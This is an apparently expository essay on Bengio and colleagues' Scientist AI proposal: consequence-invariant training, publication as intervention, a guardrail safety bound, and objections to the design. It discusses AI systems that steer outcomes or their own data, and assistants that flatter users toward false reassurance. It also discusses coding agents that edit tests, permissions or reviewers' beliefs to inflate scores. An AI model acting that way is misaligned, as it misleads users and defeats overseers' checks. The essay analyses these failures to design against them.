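Language models learn to continue human text, which is full of people's goals, flattery and lies, and Bengio and colleagues think that models may pick up human drives by imitating it. Their design therefore starts by rewriting every record in the training data in one of two forms. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations appear as plain facts, and almost everything else appears as a statement attributed to its source, with the date. For instance, the data would record as fact that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that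 the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Whether the Earth is accelerating upwards is a separate hypothesis, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability as part of explaining why the society made that statement.

In the bank example, the data would record that an auditor reported weakness, not that the bank was weak. If we asked the Predictor how likely an auditor is to report weakness, it should output 0.34. If we asked how likely a bank with such a report is to be weak, it should output 0.79. A system that had only learned to write realistic audit reports might be able to answer the first question but not the second.

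The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. This starts from a prior, which gives every possible causal model of the world some initial probability, usually more for simpler models. It then updates these probabilities on the dataset D. For a statement y in a context x, the right answer is

P(y | x, D)

Training minimises an error that is zero only when all the Predictor's answers equal this target. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they depend only on the evidence and the prior, though they can be wrong if the evidence is poor. No computer could calculate the target exactly, so another learned component, the Explainer, generates hypotheses relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates how likely each hypothesis is and averages over them to get its answer.

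### Removing the gain from influence

The Predictor's training must be consequence-invariant, which means that no training signal may depend on the effects of its published answers. The dataset is fixed before training starts. If a published answer later causes a bank run, the run can't change that Predictor's training score, although it may go into a larger dataset for training a later one. Developers also can't keep whichever version of the Predictor made the most successful published forecasts, because in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, models learned to manipulate their own data through selection between copies.

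Sealing a forecast stops it from affecting the bank, but the forecaster would still score 0.10 more if it could control the outcome. Under consequence-invariant training, the Predictor's answers can still affect the bank, but what happens to the bank no longer affects the score. If the Predictor had the power to close banks, it could close one and correctly predict that it would fail, but it would score just as well by leaving the bank alone and answering 0.79.

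So consequence-invariance removes the gain from influencing events after training, but does not remove the means of doing so. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence, and want to limit the first two. Consequence-invariant training is meant to limit goal-directedness, but limiting affordances is up to the people and software that use the Predictor.

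A Predictor with limited computing power would still benefit from control over its dataset, because it would do better with easier data. It cannot get that control within one training run, because the data already exist. Over several training runs it could, since today's answers affect tomorrow's data. A series of training runs is then a form of retraining, which can lead to a self-fulfilling forecast. The Predictor has some protection against this because it treats its own published answers as causes. If its data include its announcements as well as what happened, it can learn that announcing a bank's failure causes a bank run, instead of concluding that all the failed banks were weak.

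The argument also applies only to the training score. On a fixed dataset, a system that had learned to match the evidence might give the same answers as one that had learned the goal of having its predictions come true. Once people started using the second system, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, using swaps between possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely. The swaps leave the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way. They prove that these swaps don't change the honest posterior. To illustrate what consequence-invariance rules out, they use a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the published probability that it will move up is between 0.25 and 0.75, the actual probability equals it,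 so publishing any prediction in that range makes it accurate.

To steer the number to 5, a predictor would give a rise a probability of 0.75 whenever the number was below 5 and 0.25 whenever it was above. But swapping up and down turns −3 into 3, so a predictor that is unaffected by the swap and answers 0.75 at −3 must answer 0.25 at 3, where steering to 5 requires 0.75. It could still steer the number to 0, because pushing towards 0 from both sides looks the same after the swap. A predictor that gave the same answer to every question would also meet the definition, and if that answer was 0.9, it would announce that every bank was likely to fail. So the definition excludes some kinds of steering but doesn't guarantee that a predictor is harmless.

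### Publishing a prediction

The Predictor treats publication as an intervention, so we can ask it how likely the bank is to fail if a particular forecast is published. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, uses these answers to decide what to publish. It looks for a forecast that will still be right once people have read it:

q = the probability of failure, given the audit report and the publication of q

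Suppose the forecaster now publishes a probability, and depositors run whenever it is above 0.5. After a clean audit, two forecasts would be correct: 0.05, which causes no run, and 1, which causes a run. After a report of weakness, only a forecast of 1 is correct, because publishing 0.79 would cause a run and make failure certain.

Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose between such forecasts by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which is less likely to cause harm. After a clean audit, the scaffold would therefore publish the forecast of 0.05. This improves on retraining, where the starting point determines which forecast the system reaches. After a report of weakness, the scaffold can also use the Predictor as a guardrail, by having it estimate the probability of harm with and without publication. Publishing would raise the probability of failure from 0.79 to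 1, so a strict guardrail would withhold the forecast.

That works only until depositors notice the pattern. If the forecaster publishes after every clean audit and never after a bad one, a missing forecast is as alarming as a warning, and depositors may run anyway. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis.

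### The safety bound

A fully trained Predictor would match the honest posterior, but any real one will be imperfect, and some imperfect predictors might be dangerous. To estimate this risk, Bengio and colleagues choose a harmful event and compare two situations. In one, the guardrail checks the predictor's answers and people receive those that pass. In the other, the predictor never answers. They call a predictor dangerous if its answers raise the odds of the event by more than a chosen amount. They then group all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training error, and prove that

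probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the probability of a dangerous predictor, which is the average over all bands, is also at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a million and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a thousand.

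The bound is useful only if C × R is small, and nobody can calculate either number directly. R might be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm would require it to wrongly approve 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

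They call this figure illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But R might be far larger if the errors have a common cause. A guardrail that underestimated every risk to vulnerable users would make all 10,000 errors because of a single flaw. The paper's more detailed bound allows for this, since it becomes much weaker if the dangerous errors lie along directions in which predictors commonly vary.

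The argument that C is small depends on consequence-invariance. Training uses no information about which predictors would cause harm, so it can favour harmful ones only by accident, for example if they share some feature that also helps training. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't provide a value for C.

The argument also assumes that nobody chose the data or the prior so that honest answers would lead to harm, and that the honest posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail over a long series of answers, even though many small risks can add up. The bound doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or several Predictors that interact, and it is least reassuring about harms that need no coordination. For example, one wrong announcement can make a sound bank fail, so predictors that would do this may not be rare.

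Researchers could test the claim about R by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar levels of error. Finding many would refute the claim, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it. Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result that doesn't need the assumption about C. If the Predictor gets ever closer to the honest posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor eventually becomes safe too, but the result doesn't show whether it is safe before then.

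### Objections to the design

The Predictor might contain an inner optimiser with a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser could do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and that the bound covers such patterns whatever their cause. This is a fair use of the theorem, but it makes the argument depend entirely on C and R. A learned goal is also one of the few things that would coordinate thousands of errors, which is a reason to doubt estimates that treat the errors as independent.

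The Predictor might also have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". In this design, the Explainer has to state its hypotheses in ordinary language, and their probabilities go into the answer. A plausible explanation that didn't support its conclusion would therefore increase the training error. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because some beliefs may be impossible to put into words. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, in summarizing Bengio, describes the remaining guarantee as a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. A guardrail needs slightly more than this. If the Predictor fails to use its knowledge of a danger, its answer has to be uncertain, so that the guardrail errs on the side of caution.

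Surrounding software can turn a predictor into an agent. A short program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely some goal is after each possible action, then take the action that makes the goal most likely. The Predictor would be unchanged, but the program's choice of action would have a control incentive on everything through which the action affects the goal. This replaces the explanation step in Karnofsky's tool with an execution step. Bengio and colleagues reply that the agency would then be in code that people can read, and that the Predictor could veto dangerous actions. They leave the safety of such agents to later work.

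This gap matters because many customers want agents. Bengio told Wiblin in an interview that his talks had focused too much on predictors without goals, while the world is demanding and building agents that have them. In the short term, he proposes using the Predictor to improve the guardrails around agents that nobody fully trusts. The Predictor would track the likely effects of an agent's actions, and the scaffold would use its answers to block dangerous actions.

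Critics outside the project have wider doubts. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay that predates the 2026 paper, argues that the project's researchers haven't thought through what would follow if they succeeded, and that the project would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also questions on philosophical grounds how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly addresses this last point by having the Predictor also predict its own published answers. It doesn't address the worry about success, since an accurate Predictor would be a valuable component for anyone building a capable agent.

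### A forecaster, an assistant and a coding agent

The same test gives quite different results for three kinds of system.

| System | What its job requires it to respond to | Control incentives beyond its output and score |
|---|---|---|
| sealed forecaster | the audit and the bank's condition | none |
| assistant trained on user approval | the facts and what the user needs to know | the user's beliefs |
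| coding agent | the code, the instructions and the test results | the code, and possibly the tests, its permissions and its reviewers |

The sealed forecaster passes as long as the forecast is all it can produce.

Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of their answers. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the design, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training a model to please people means training it to "care" about the consequences of what it produces, which leads to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In a diagram of this training, a path runs from the assistant's answer through the user's beliefs and approval to the score, so the diagram allows a control incentive on those beliefs.

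Suppose depositors privately ask an assistant whether their banks are safe, and rate the answers straight away. They approve of 80% of reassuring answers and 60% of warnings, because believing their money is safe puts them in a better mood. To maximize approval, the assistant should reassure everyone. It has a control incentive on the depositors' beliefs but no response incentive on the condition of their banks, so it has no use for bank audits. Of 34 depositors whose banks have bad audits, 27 have their money in a weak bank, and the assistant tells them the bank is safe.

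If depositors waited until the end of the month and approved only of answers that had turned out right, the assistant should follow the audit. Some influence on users' beliefs is acceptable, since a good teacher also earns approval by changing what students believe. But the assistant has to earn approval by making those beliefs true, which is hard to arrange when users can't check the answer.

Scoring the assistant by the approval that a separate model predicts can have the same weakness as scoring a recommender by predicted clicks. Earlier answers had already influenced the beliefs of the people whose ratings the model learned from, so the model may still reward whatever wording pleased them.

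Bengio and colleagues cite some direct evidence of harm. A 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and others found that sycophantic AI weakens people's intentions to act considerately towards others and makes them more dependent on it. This finding doesn't show how much of the flattery comes from training on approval, because a model could also learn to flatter by imitating people who flatter.

A coding agent is further from a tool. It edits files, runs tests, reads the results and tries again, so it both tracks and steers, like the thermostat. It needs a control incentive on the code because its job is to change the code. It can meet the standard for a tool only if we count the code as its output, and we then have to ask what else its actions influence that affects its score.

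The tests may be one such thing. Suppose an agent can complete 80% of its tasks properly, and its score is the share of tasks for which the tests pass. If it can edit the tests, it can raise its score from 80% to 100% without writing better code. Making the tests read-only prevents this, but the agent may still be able to raise its score through its permissions or the program that records the results.

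Under Karnofsky's approach, the agent would propose changes and a person would decide whether to accept them. The agent then can't change the running software directly, and the reviewer may catch mistakes. But if developers train the agent on which proposals reviewers accept, its score depends on what reviewers believe about the code. A reviewer who can't follow a long, complicated change has to judge it without being able to check it, much like a depositor who can't check the bank.
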